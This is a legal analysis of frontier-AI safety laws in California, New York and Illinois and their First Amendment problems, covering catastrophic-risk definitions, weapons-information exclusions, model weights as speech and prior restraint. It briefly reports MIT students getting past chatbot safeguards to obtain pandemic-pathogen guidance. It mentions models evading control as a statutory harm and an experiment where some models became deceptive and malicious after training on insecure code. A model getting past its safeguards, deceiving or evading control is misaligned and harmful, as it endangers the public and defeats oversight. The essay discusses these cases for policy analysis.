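Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's frontier law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's thresholds, behaviours and exclusions, and Davis Wright Tremaine calls its definition "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. The three states share a column in this table because they agree on what counts as a catastrophe, though they differ on matters such as audits and reporting deadlines.

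| | SB 1047, as vetoed | RAISE Act, as first passed | SB 53, amended RAISE Act and Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | "Mass casualties", undefined | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Financial threshold | At least $500 million in damage | At least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in lost or damaged property |
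| Single incident required | No | No | Yes |
| Causation | Model caused or materially enabled the harm | Same, with a stricter test if another person inflicted the harm | Developer's work on the model materially contributes to the harm |
| Crimes by a model | Any that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Same | Murder, assault, extortion and theft |
| Human involvement in those crimes | Limited oversight | No meaningful intervention | No meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision |
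| Evading control | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Critical infrastructure | Named in the cyberattack provision | Not named | Not named |
| Catch-all for comparable harms | Yes | No | No |
| Lawful federal activity | Not excluded | Not excluded | Excluded |
| Lost share value | Not excluded | Not excluded | Excluded |

California's SB 53 has a second version of the definition in its whistleblower protections. It refers to foundation models in general, so an employee of a frontier developer can report a catastrophic danger from one of the company's smaller models.

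SB 1047 defined critical infrastructure as systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect on the state's security, economy, public health or safety. Its cyberattack provision applied only to attacks on those systems, but it covered models that gave a person "precise instructions" for an attack as well as models that carried one out. SB 53 covers attacks on any target, including a retailer or a film studio, but only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. SB 53 is easier to defend against a free-speech challenge because its cyberattack provision doesn't depend on what a model tells people about hacking.

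A text from the Louisiana Legislature has the same casualty and property thresholds and single-incident rule as California's but, unlike California's, limits its cyberattack provision to critical infrastructure such as energy production.

### Why a catch-all could let content back in

SB 1047 ended its list of harms with "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. The specific items limited both the size of the harm and how it came about, but this catch-all limited only the size.

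An official who objected to a chatbot's political output could have tried to use this clause. Suppose a model floods social media with false reports of attacks on polling stations, and turnout collapses. Nobody dies and no property is damaged, so the specific items probably do not apply. The official could still argue that ruining an election is a grave harm to public security, as severe as a $500 million cyberattack. To decide, a court would have to judge how harmful the false reports were, which means judging their content.

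A comment in *Guide to SB 1047*, on the discussion site LessWrong, imagines Newsom making a similar argument. He demands that the attorney general shut down xAI's chatbot Grok because it threatens democracy, and the attorney general replies that the bill is about catastrophes, "not mean posts on X". The commenter says the bill covers only weapons of mass destruction, mass casualties and $500 million in damage, and doubts a court would accept that posts had caused that much damage. But the commenter leaves out the catch-all, under which Newsom could have argued that the harm was comparable without proving any dollar amount.

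Newsom would probably have lost in court anyway. Judges usually interpret general words at the end of a list in light of the specific items before them, which in SB 1047 were weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes. They also tend to avoid interpretations that would make a law unconstitutional. But a developer would have had to decide what the clause meant long before a court did, and a cautious one might have restricted its model's political answers because of the bill's release ban.

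A catch-all would probably do less harm in a law without a release ban, such as SB 53, but it would still leave developers unsure which risks they had to write about. A state attorney general could accuse a company of breaking the law by failing to assess misinformation, and the company might find it easier to add a chapter on misinformation than to fight the accusation.

One reasonable argument for a catch-all is that legislators cannot predict every catastrophe. SB 53 already omits the bombing and the factory explosion, and neither omission is needed to protect free speech. A drafter could add specific behaviours to the list, such as causing mass casualties through the unsafe operation of industrial equipment. The drafter could instead write a catch-all that keeps the casualty threshold and applies only to physical injuries a model causes directly by controlling machinery or software. Neither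 change would cover false reports about polling stations.

Without a catch-all, legislators have to keep the list up to date. John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. A closed list of catastrophes can become outdated for the same reason. California's SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier models and their developers annually, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. Reviews in New York and Illinois are broader. The office that administers New York's law must include any recommended changes to it in its annual reports from 2028, and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency must do the same for Illinois's law from 2029.

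## Weapons instructions and the exception for public information

The "expert-level assistance" in SB 53's weapons item could be a design file or a program, but a chatbot usually gives it as text. SB 53 does not define the phrase or require that the developer wanted to help anyone build a weapon.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students got past the safeguards of several chatbots within an hour. The students used the chatbots to identify four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and to get detailed instructions meant for people without training. The chatbots provided only information, and US courts protect much dangerous information.

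### Incitement and instruction

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the best-known case on dangerous speech, the Supreme Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating violence or lawbreaking only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), the Court cited *Brandenburg* in 2002 when it ruled that the government may not ban speech merely for raising the chance of a crime "at some indefinite future time". Under the *Brandenburg* test, a state could almost never restrict a chatbot's answer about weapons, since an attack might follow years later or not at all.

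*Brandenburg v. Ohio* is about advocacy. The Court distinguished teaching that violence is morally right from preparing a group to commit it. An essay praising a poison attack is normally protected, and it is also outside SB 53 because it does not help anyone make or release a weapon.

Courts treat instructions more like other help with a crime. In *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), which concerned picketing meant to force a company into an illegal business arrangement, the Supreme Court held that speech forming an integral part of a crime is not protected just because it is speech. Lower courts have extended this idea to instructions and software. The Ninth Circuit refused to give an automatic First Amendment defence to a publisher who sold drug-making instructions by mail. It also held that *Brandenburg* did not protect people who distributed a computer program for recording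 and analysing illegal bets. The betting program is the closest of these examples to a frontier model, although its purpose was far narrower than a chatbot's.

### The murder manual and the federal ban

In 1993 a hired killer in Maryland murdered three people, following a manual for contract killers published by Paladin Enterprises. The victims' families sued the publisher for aiding and abetting the murders. To get a quick ruling on its free-speech defence, Paladin formally agreed that it had intended criminals to use the book to plan and commit murder. The trial court ruled for Paladin anyway. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), the Fourth Circuit reversed that ruling and sent the case back for trial.

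Intent and specificity decided the appeal. Paladin had admitted the intent, and Luttig found the instructions so detailed that it was as if the instructor were present at the murder. Luttig did not require the crime to be imminent. He relied on the Justice Department's view that imminence, though it matters when the government restricts advocacy, matters little when someone deliberately explains how to commit a crime. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Hit Man Manual* nevertheless summarises the ruling as a finding that the book prepared people for imminent lawless action.

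Luttig also wrote that, for publishers who mean no harm, the First Amendment may sometimes bar liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that readers could misuse information. AI developers are usually in this position, because they can foresee that someone will ask for help with a weapon but try to prevent the model from giving it. *Rice* therefore offers little support for making a developer pay damages for what its model wrote, but it is less of an obstacle to a law that only requires the developer to assess the danger.

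No jury decided whether Paladin was liable. The Supreme Court declined to hear the publisher's appeal, the European Audiovisual Observatory reported. *First Amendment Takes a Hit in Paladin Press Case*, from the publishers' association IBPA, reports that Paladin's insurer then chose not to risk a trial.

Congress also made intent and knowledge decisive when it banned weapons instruction in 1999. Under 18 U.S.C. 842(p)(2), it is a crime to teach or distribute information about making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction in either of two situations:

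- The person intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence.
- The person knows that the particular recipient intends to use it for such a crime.

The maximum sentence is 20 years. Nobody has to carry out an attack, and the information need not be especially detailed or secret.

Congress took four years to settle on this wording. The Congressional Research Service traces the ban to the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Within hours of the attack, a recipe for a similar bomb appeared online. Senator Dianne Feinstein's first proposal covered anyone who shared such information knowing that it would be used for a crime. A chemistry textbook publisher might know that some reader would misuse its books without suspecting any particular one. In 1997 the Justice Department advised Congress that the government can rarely punish people for spreading truthful information they obtained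 lawfully, even when it is dangerous. The department thought the ban would be constitutional in most or all cases if it required either intent that the information be used for a crime or knowledge that a particular recipient would use it for one. Congress adopted that limit.

Section 842(p) has no exception for public information. An exception would have defeated its purpose, because the Justice Department had found detailed instructions in reference books, in the underground press and on the internet. Under this law, state of mind separates a chemistry teacher from an accomplice. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has no intent requirement, so it needs another way to exclude ordinary teaching.

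### The hydrogen-bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren of the federal district court in Wisconsin issued a preliminary injunction against publishing the article's technical parts. He believed it was the first such prior restraint in US history.

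Neither Morland nor the magazine wanted anyone to build a bomb, and Warren called their campaign for public debate "laudable". But the Atomic Energy Act required only that they had reason to believe the information would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but Warren thought it might help a medium-sized country get a hydrogen bomb sooner by steering it away from mistakes. He blocked publication largely because the possible harm was so great, reasoning that a court could later correct a mistaken limit on the press but could not undo a nuclear war.

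Morland's defenders said his facts were already public. The government replied that it could restrict even public facts once someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" them into something dangerous. Warren found that the article contained vital concepts missing from the public literature, so he did not need to rely on that argument. But he added that a writer needs expertise to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones and to make the right guesses.

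In June, after newspapers and magazines had published related material, the defendants asked Judge Warren to lift the injunction. He refused in his second order in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). He found that those articles were speculative and vague, and that only Morland's article accurately and comprehensively explained all three key concepts. He also held that two government reports were not in the public domain, although a library at Los Alamos had mistakenly kept them on open shelves for several years.

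Other newspapers then published the secret, the government dropped its case, and the article appeared in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. No appeals court reviewed Warren's reasoning. The case is weak authority for a state legislature, especially because Warren relied on a federal statute about nuclear secrets. But few other judges have had to decide when scattered public facts become something new.

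### What the public-information exclusion covers

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, in AGORA's copy, leaves out risks from a model's answers when the public can already find the same information elsewhere in a "substantially similar form", as long as the other source is not itself a foundation model. This builds the idea of marginal risk into the definition, so a developer does not have to treat an answer as a catastrophic risk, however alarming its subject, if the model only repeats information already available in a library.

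The exclusion protects much of ordinary science. A model can explain how nerve agents affect the body or recount the history of the atomic bomb without adding to its developer's duties. The exclusion also makes the law easier to defend, because the state is not burdening a company when its model repeats what a published book says.

The statute gives no examples. The answers in this table are the most natural readings of its words, and no court has tested them.

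| What the model gives the user | Excluded? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A passage that also appears in a textbook | Yes | The form is the same |
| A plain summary of one published article | Probably | The content and its arrangement are close to the original |
| A working plan assembled from many publications | Probably not | No public source contains the plan |
| Advice on why a particular attempt failed | Probably not | The advice depends on the user's situation |
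| Text matching a leaked document that is still online | Probably | SB 53 does not require lawful publication |
| Text matching a web page that another chatbot wrote | Unclear | The page is public, but a foundation model is arguably its source |

The assembled plan is the most important case. A developer could argue that because the exclusion refers to "information", each fact in the plan must be compared with public sources separately, and the whole plan is excluded if every fact is public. This reading would leave little of the weapons item, because models learn much of what they know from published text. It also conflicts with the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's account of marginal risk, which counts a model's ability to combine public information as part of the danger. Warren's comparison of Morland's article with the scattered press reports also weighs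 against this reading. The words "substantially similar form" would mean little if the arrangement of the facts didn't matter.

The exclusion applies however hard the public source is to find. A model might reproduce an obscure paper that only a specialist could have located, and save an attacker months of work. Warren thought that saving time could matter a great deal with weapons of this kind, but under SB 53 the exclusion still applies if the paper is accessible. The vetoed SB 1047 had a narrower exclusion, for information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. A drafter who worries about obscure sources could restore that wording, but it would lead to more arguments about what an ordinary person can find.

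SB 53 also does not set a date for comparing a model's output with public information. Suppose a developer reports that its model can produce a dangerous plan, and a month later somebody posts a similar plan online. The risk from the model's answer might then no longer count under the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, even though the public is in more danger. A bill could set the date as the day of the model's release and require a new comparison at each yearly review of the developer's framework.

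To rely on the exclusion, a careful company would have to search for the most dangerous material available to show that an answer is already public. Publishing a list of what it found would help attackers, but SB 53 allows redactions that are necessary for public safety, which should cover such a list.

### Whether the weapons item makes the law content-based

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (2024) describes a theory critics used against SB 1047, that a model's outputs are protected speech and limiting what a model may write therefore limits expression. The theory also applies to SB 53's weapons item, because deciding whether a model gives expert-level help with a weapon requires examining what its answers are about. The casualty threshold makes the law apply less often, but the rule still depends on the subject of the answers.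 The public-information exclusion also requires comparing the content of those answers with what is already public.

A law can also be content-based without forbidding anything. The Congressional Research Service cites *Simon & Schuster v. Crime Victims Board* (1991), in which the Supreme Court struck down a New York law that took criminals' earnings from books describing their crimes and set the money aside for victims. Criminals could still publish, but the Court found that the law placed a financial burden on works because of their content and was not narrowly tailored.

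SB 53 arguably puts some pressure on content too, since a large developer must follow its own framework or face a fine. If the framework promises that the model will refuse requests for help with weapons, the state could fine the developer for breaking that promise.

Defenders of the law can answer that the developer chose to make the promise. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they deal with catastrophic risk, but it sets no standard for how much risk is acceptable. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could apparently release a model that answered every question about weapons and still comply with SB 53, if it had assessed the risk, described it honestly and followed its framework. Section 842(p) and other criminal laws would still apply.

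The duty to assess also differs from the burden in *Simon & Schuster*. New York took the money because of what an author had written. A large frontier developer has to assess weapons risks because of its computing power and revenue, even if its model refuses every dangerous request. The subject of weapons determines what the developer must examine and report, so the duty mainly raises a question of compelled speech.

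Salib and colleagues go further and defend SB 1047, which could have required safeguards against dangerous answers. They compare such a law to a ban on outdoor fires during a drought, which is valid even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. The comparison is imperfect because a fire ban covers every fire, while the weapons item covers only one subject. They also argue that help with mass-casualty weapons would almost certainly fall into an unprotected category, such as speech integral to a crime. *Rice* makes this less certain for a developer that never intended the crime. Much of their case depends on the separate claim that model output is generally not human expression.

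For SB 53 as written, the defenders have the better argument, because no duty to assess or publish depends on whether the model has given a dangerous answer. The critics would have a stronger case against a bill that required models to refuse certain questions. Even then, a state would be better placed to defend the bill than California was to defend its election-deepfake law, because it could point to the harm at stake and to the working group's finding, quoted by Senator Scott Wiener's office, that evidence of models adding to weapons risks from novices had grown. The public-information exclusion would help show that the law was narrowly tailored, although applying it requires someone to compare texts.

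A drafter can reduce the remaining risk by regulating capabilities instead of individual answers. SB 53 does this in its framework duty, which concerns whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". A bill that made developers liable for each set of weapons instructions would carry less risk if it required intent or knowledge, as section 842(p) does, but it would then hardly ever apply to a developer that was merely careless.

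## Regulating how models are built and released: code, weights and prior restraint

A state that wants to prevent AI catastrophes can regulate how a company builds a model, how it releases the model, or what the model writes. Rules about building include duties to test a model, protect it from theft and respond to accidents. They are the easiest to defend under the First Amendment, because a company that runs a test or secures a server is not publishing anything. Rules about release are harder to defend, since releasing software can be a form of publication. Rules about what a model writes are the hardest to defend, because they restrict words that people want to read.

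Rules about conduct can still affect speech. A three-month safety test, for example, delays everything the model would have written in those months. Courts usually judge such rules by intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court used this kind of test to uphold the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest, because the government's need for people to keep their cards did not depend on what they meant by burning them.

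Intermediate scrutiny is much easier to satisfy than strict scrutiny, so a release rule's chances of being upheld depend heavily on whether the court thinks the rule targets a model's message or its function. Three appeals courts have considered that question for ordinary software.

### Three cases about publishing code

Daniel Bernstein invented an encryption method called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. He wanted to publish its source code (the form of a program that people write and read), a paper describing the method and instructions in English. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to "export" any of the three. It exempted the paper only after he sued. The Commerce Department took over the licensing in 1996, and its rules treated posting encryption code on the internet as an export if foreigners could get it.

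A Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code could make a computer do. The majority answered that expression does not lose its protection merely because it also has a function. It reasoned that otherwise the government could require a licence for speaking to computers once they could obey spoken commands.

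The majority then held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Officials decided each application by asking whether the export was consistent with national security and foreign policy, which left them almost complete discretion. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline, and an applicant could not challenge a refusal in court. The dissenting judge thought exporting encryption code was usually conduct, because most people want the code to encrypt their messages and have no interest in reading it.

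In an order on September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The larger group never ruled. Lawyers still cite the opinion for its reasoning, but no court has to follow it.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same export rules. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but would need a licence to export it in electronic form. The trial court held that encryption source code was too functional for First Amendment protection.

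The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) reversed that ruling. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Judges consider what the code does at the next step, when they apply intermediate scrutiny and weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The government must then show that the harm it fears is real and "not merely conjectural". Because the government had just amended the export rules, the court sent the case back without deciding whether they met this test.

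Universal City Studios v. Corley concerned a program called DeCSS, which removed the encryption that film studios put on DVDs to prevent copying. In November 1999 Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted the program on his website with an article about it. He said that leaving out the code would have been like printing a story about a picture without the picture. Eight studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids distributing tools for getting around such protection, and a judge ordered Corley to remove the program.

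In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed with Corley that code can be speech, but upheld the order because it targeted only what the program did. The court compared the order to a ban on skeleton keys that open jail cells. Such a ban is content-neutral even if some of the keys have slogans on them. The order therefore faced only intermediate scrutiny, which it satisfied because preventing piracy is a substantial interest and Corley had not suggested a less restrictive way to stop the program from spreading worldwide within moments.

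Corley had argued that a program is like a recipe, which courts treat as speech. The judges disagreed because a program can take effect after a single click, while a recipe has no effect until somebody reads it, understands it and decides to cook.

*Junger* and *Corley* are still good law in their circuits. Both courts accepted that code can be speech, but neither held that this bars the government from regulating it.

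### Whether model weights are speech

Weights are billions of numbers that a computer sets during training and then uses to produce answers. None of the three cases involved anything quite like them. A state that restricts open-weight models has to justify the restriction under the First Amendment if publishing weights counts as expression, and has much more freedom if it does not.

In 2024 the Commerce Department asked for comments on open-weight models. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict publishing and using them. The Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a joint comment warning that export controls on weights might hinder scientific dialogue. In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had represented Bernstein, again argued that code is speech,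 this time against export controls on language models (EFF).

The best argument for treating model weights as speech is that researchers share them for much the same reason Bernstein wanted to share his code. Other scientists can then test a claim about a model instead of taking it on trust. Weights also resemble scientific data, which courts may protect even when it consists only of numbers.

Another argument for protection starts from the values that developers train into their models. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a web designer to create wedding websites with messages she opposed. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a written set of principles. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, contends that making such a model expresses the company's values, so the government may not force Anthropic to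 make one with different values. This would be a serious objection to a law dictating which opinions models should have, but a much weaker one to a law requiring developers to guard the weights.

Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, disagrees with the organisations that want First Amendment protection for model weights. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), Rozenshtein argues that code is speech only when people use it much as they use other forms of communication. Programmers read source code to learn what other programmers were thinking, but even a skilled engineer learns almost nothing from a printout of weights, which are mainly used to tell a computer how to respond to an input.

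He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. A padlock is not speech, even though handing someone a new one may be the best way to explain how it works. Otherwise, robbing a bank would also be speech, because it is a very effective way to teach bank robbery. Salib and colleagues add that model weights are almost never anyone's expression, because no human writes them.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach a similar conclusion about weights but would protect training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They compare weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion on object code, because Snuffle did not involve any, although Mark and Scher write that the court refused to treat it as speech. The Second Circuit later noted that experienced programmers can read object code, and that a novel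 written in ones and zeros would still be protected.

The difficulty of reading weights is therefore a weak reason to deny them protection. A better reason is that people who share weights seldom use the numbers to communicate with each other. This makes a general right to publish weights unlikely, although the argument will weaken if researchers get better at reading them.

Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. First, restricting weights might prevent people from using a model at all, much as banning a video game's software would prevent people from playing it. He thinks this will seldom matter, because most people use models through a website and don't need the weights. Second, someone might publish weights to protest AI regulation. A court would then apply the same kind of test as in *O'Brien*, and the government could win if its reason for restricting the weights had nothing to do with the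 protest.

Under *Corley*, a state could regulate what weights do even if weights are speech. This argument is strongest for two of the three model behaviours in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk: committing cyberattacks or crimes on its own, and evading control. In both cases the model causes harm without anyone reading its answers and acting on them, so it resembles DeCSS.

The third behaviour, expert-level help with a weapon, is closer to a set of written instructions. A person has to read the model's output and decide to follow it, so a challenger could argue that the state is restricting the weights because of the information people could get from them. The state could reply that a model, unlike written instructions, can answer questions and correct a user's mistakes. A drafter who wants to limit the release of weights could put each behaviour in its own clause and provide that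 the others survive if a court strikes one down.

Some opponents of regulation also doubt that the code cases will be enough. Dean Ball, quoted in Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, wants lawsuits to establish that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression. He thinks it should matter a lot that the technology is a language model.

### Whether a model's answers are speech

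Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson made an early case for protecting AI models' answers in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They argue that a model does not need rights of its own, because the company that shapes what it tends to write has speech rights, and users have a right to read the answers and use them in their own speech. Similarly, the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda without deciding that foreign governments have First Amendment rights.

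In *AI + 1A*, a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) relies on the right to receive information and on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). In *Moody*, the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or rank posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that a platform which selects posts under its own content rules is making editorial choices, as a newspaper does.

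Barthold argues that AI companies make similar choices when they select training data, set goals for a model's behaviour and decide what it should refuse. Soon after the ruling, Paradis (2024) also concluded that laws about language models raise serious First Amendment questions.

*Moody* does not settle the matter, because the platforms were choosing among posts that people had written and applying standards that people had set. A developer does not choose its model's individual answers and may be surprised by them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately in *Moody* that the connection to a human's editorial choice might be weaker if a platform left the decisions to an AI tool.

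Salib argues in the *Washington University Law Review* that a model's answers are not protected speech, because no speaker with rights is communicating them. But limits on answers could still burden people's ability to listen and to use tools for speaking, as limits on loudspeakers do, so he concludes that the government would still have to justify them, under a less demanding test. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) go further in *Intentionally Unintentional*. They argue that because models have no intentions, their output is not speech and users have no First Amendment right to receive it.

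This argument is less convincing when a person uses a model to write something. If a voter asks a chatbot to draft a letter to a newspaper and then sends it, the voter is plainly speaking. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text produced this way. They are more sceptical about listeners' rights, because hearing a sound, such as a tree falling, does not make it speech.

A federal court considered whether a chatbot's output is speech in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with its chatbots for months, died by suicide in 2024. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the lawsuit continue, writing that she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. However, she allowed the company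 to rely on its users' right to receive speech.

The decision is narrower than some accounts suggest. Conway did not rule that chatbot output can never be speech, and she might have changed her mind after hearing evidence. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

A drafter cannot know which side will win this argument, so the bill should be written to survive either way. Mark and Scher likewise urge policymakers to assume that AI models have a high level of protection. A duty to secure weights against theft would be valid even if every word a chatbot writes were protected, but a duty to make the chatbot refuse certain questions might not be.

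### How risky each drafting option is

The table grades several kinds of rule by how likely a First Amendment challenge is to succeed. The grades are estimates because courts have decided little about frontier models.

| Rule | Effect on speech | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Protect unreleased weights from theft | Almost none | Low |
| Test for dangerous capabilities, without having to pass | Some delay | Low |
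| Shut down the developer's own copies after a serious accident | Interrupts answers because of harm that has occurred | Low to moderate |
| Pass a test that requires refusing certain questions | Controls answers on particular subjects | Moderate to high |
| Pay a fine for having released an unreasonably risky model | Discourages some releases | Moderate |
| Obey a court order against a planned release | Stops the release in advance | High if release is expression |
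| Get government approval under clear criteria, with a deadline and appeal | Stops every release until an official agrees | High |
| Get government approval at an official's discretion | Same, and lets officials punish critics | Very high |

SB 53 requires a large developer's frontier AI framework to describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers, but it sets no minimum level of security. A legislature could require specific precautions, such as limiting how many employees can copy the weights. This would add little First Amendment risk, because nobody has a free-speech right to break into a company's servers.

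The word "unreleased" is important. A security rule that required a developer to prevent all unauthorised use of its weights might in practice forbid publishing them, because the developer can't control what strangers do with their copies.

Testing rules are legally safest when they let the developer release the model whatever the result. If a model has to pass, the developer may need to retrain it, which changes its answers. Mark and Scher note that such training can have unintended effects. In one experiment, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and some of the models became malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. A challenger could therefore argue that requiring a model to pass a test for weapons knowledge would also change its answers about politics. Mark and Scher doubt that this amounts to censorship, since the state would be trying to prevent violence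 rather than criticism, but they accept that a court might find such a test content-based and apply strict scrutiny.

#### A duty not to release a dangerous model

Under SB 1047's release ban, a developer would have decided for itself whether its model posed an unreasonable risk, and would not have needed anyone's permission to release it. The state could have sued if it disagreed with the developer's decision.

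The Chamber of Progress called the ban a prior restraint, which is debatable. The Supreme Court has described prior restraints as orders by officials or judges that forbid a communication before it occurs. A law that imposes a fine afterwards usually falls outside that description, although Mark and Scher use a broader definition that includes prohibitions in statutes. The label matters because courts presume that a prior restraint is unconstitutional.

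A release ban can cause problems even if it isn't labeled a prior restraint. Because "unreasonable risk" is vague, a cautious developer might withhold a model that a court would have allowed. The ban also most burdens developers who publish weights, since they can't withdraw a model that later turns out to be dangerous.

The risk is greatest if the state asks a judge to block a planned release. If the release is expression, the judge's order would be a classic prior restraint. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that publication had to threaten "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" for a court to block it. A forecast that a model might help someone make a pathogen would rarely meet that standard. The government did win an order in *United States v. Progressive*,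 but it relied on a federal statute on nuclear secrets.

A drafter who still wants a release ban could limit the remedy to penalties after release, and let a judge order a model offline only once it has caused serious harm. The drafter should also define unreasonable risk by measurable capabilities, so that developers can tell in advance which models the ban covers. These changes would make the law easier to defend, but the state could not use a court order to prevent the first catastrophe.

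#### Government approval before release

The MONITOR Act, a federal proposal by Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, Transformer reported in December 2026. A separate Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Either could be a prior restraint, but the approval rule is riskier because it keeps harmless models as well as dangerous ones off the market until an official signs off, whereas officials with a power to block must act to stop a model.

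A permit requirement can affect speech without being a prior restraint. A newspaper needs a building permit for a new printing plant, and a city could misuse its permit power to punish the paper. Courts generally tolerate this risk because building permits apply to everyone and newspapers seldom need them. In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit distinguished the encryption rules from such permits because cryptographers had to seek government approval whenever they had something new to publish. Frontier developers release models often, so if a court regarded release as expression, an approval rule would put them in much the same position.

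A licensing requirement that restrains speech can sometimes be constitutional if it includes adequate procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a decision within a short, fixed time and prompt review by a court. The censor also had to go to court and prove that the film was unprotected. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court relaxed these requirements for content-neutral permits, such as those for large events in a park, but still required clear standards and effective court review. A bill that requires approval for AI models therefore needs clear standards whether or not the requirement is content-neutral.

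Mark and Scher think that an approval system with these safeguards would probably survive a constitutional challenge, but they worry that agencies work too slowly for such a fast-changing technology. A careful evaluation might take months, and a court might consider that too long to delay protected speech. A bill could solve the constitutional problem by allowing release automatically when the deadline passes, but a dangerous model might then reach the public because an agency was short of staff.

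If a court applied strict scrutiny, Mark and Scher would rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching law and peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations, without proof that those organisations were about to attack. The case shows that the government can sometimes restrict speech to prevent uncertain future harm. But the Court stressed that the law covered only speech coordinated with terrorist organisations, which weakens the comparison because a developer that releases a model to the public is not coordinating with any.

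#### Comparisons with drugs, aircraft and exports

Supporters of requiring approval before a model's release often point out that other dangerous products need it. The Food and Drug Administration reviews trials of a new drug before anyone can sell it. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and then its production. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the construction and operation of reactors. These agencies act before a disaster happens, and their approval requirements are not generally considered censorship.

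The comparison to pills and jet engines is a good argument that approval can be sensible policy, but it is a weaker answer to the First Amendment objection because those products do not express anything. It helps answer that objection only if a court has already decided that releasing a model is not expression, or that the agency is concerned only with what the model does.

The Second Circuit ruled in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000) that the government could require registration from people who sold a program telling users when to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers had told customers to obey the program "with no second-guessing". The court held that instructions meant to bypass a person's judgment were not protected speech, although the same words offered as advice might have been. By this reasoning, a state could more easily license an AI agent that runs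 a power plant than a chatbot that discusses one. However, the case concerned registration, which is a lighter burden than approval of each new product.

Export controls are the most awkward comparison for supporters. They show that the government already licenses some software, but they were also the rules at issue in *Bernstein* and *Junger*, where appeals courts recognised source code as protected expression.

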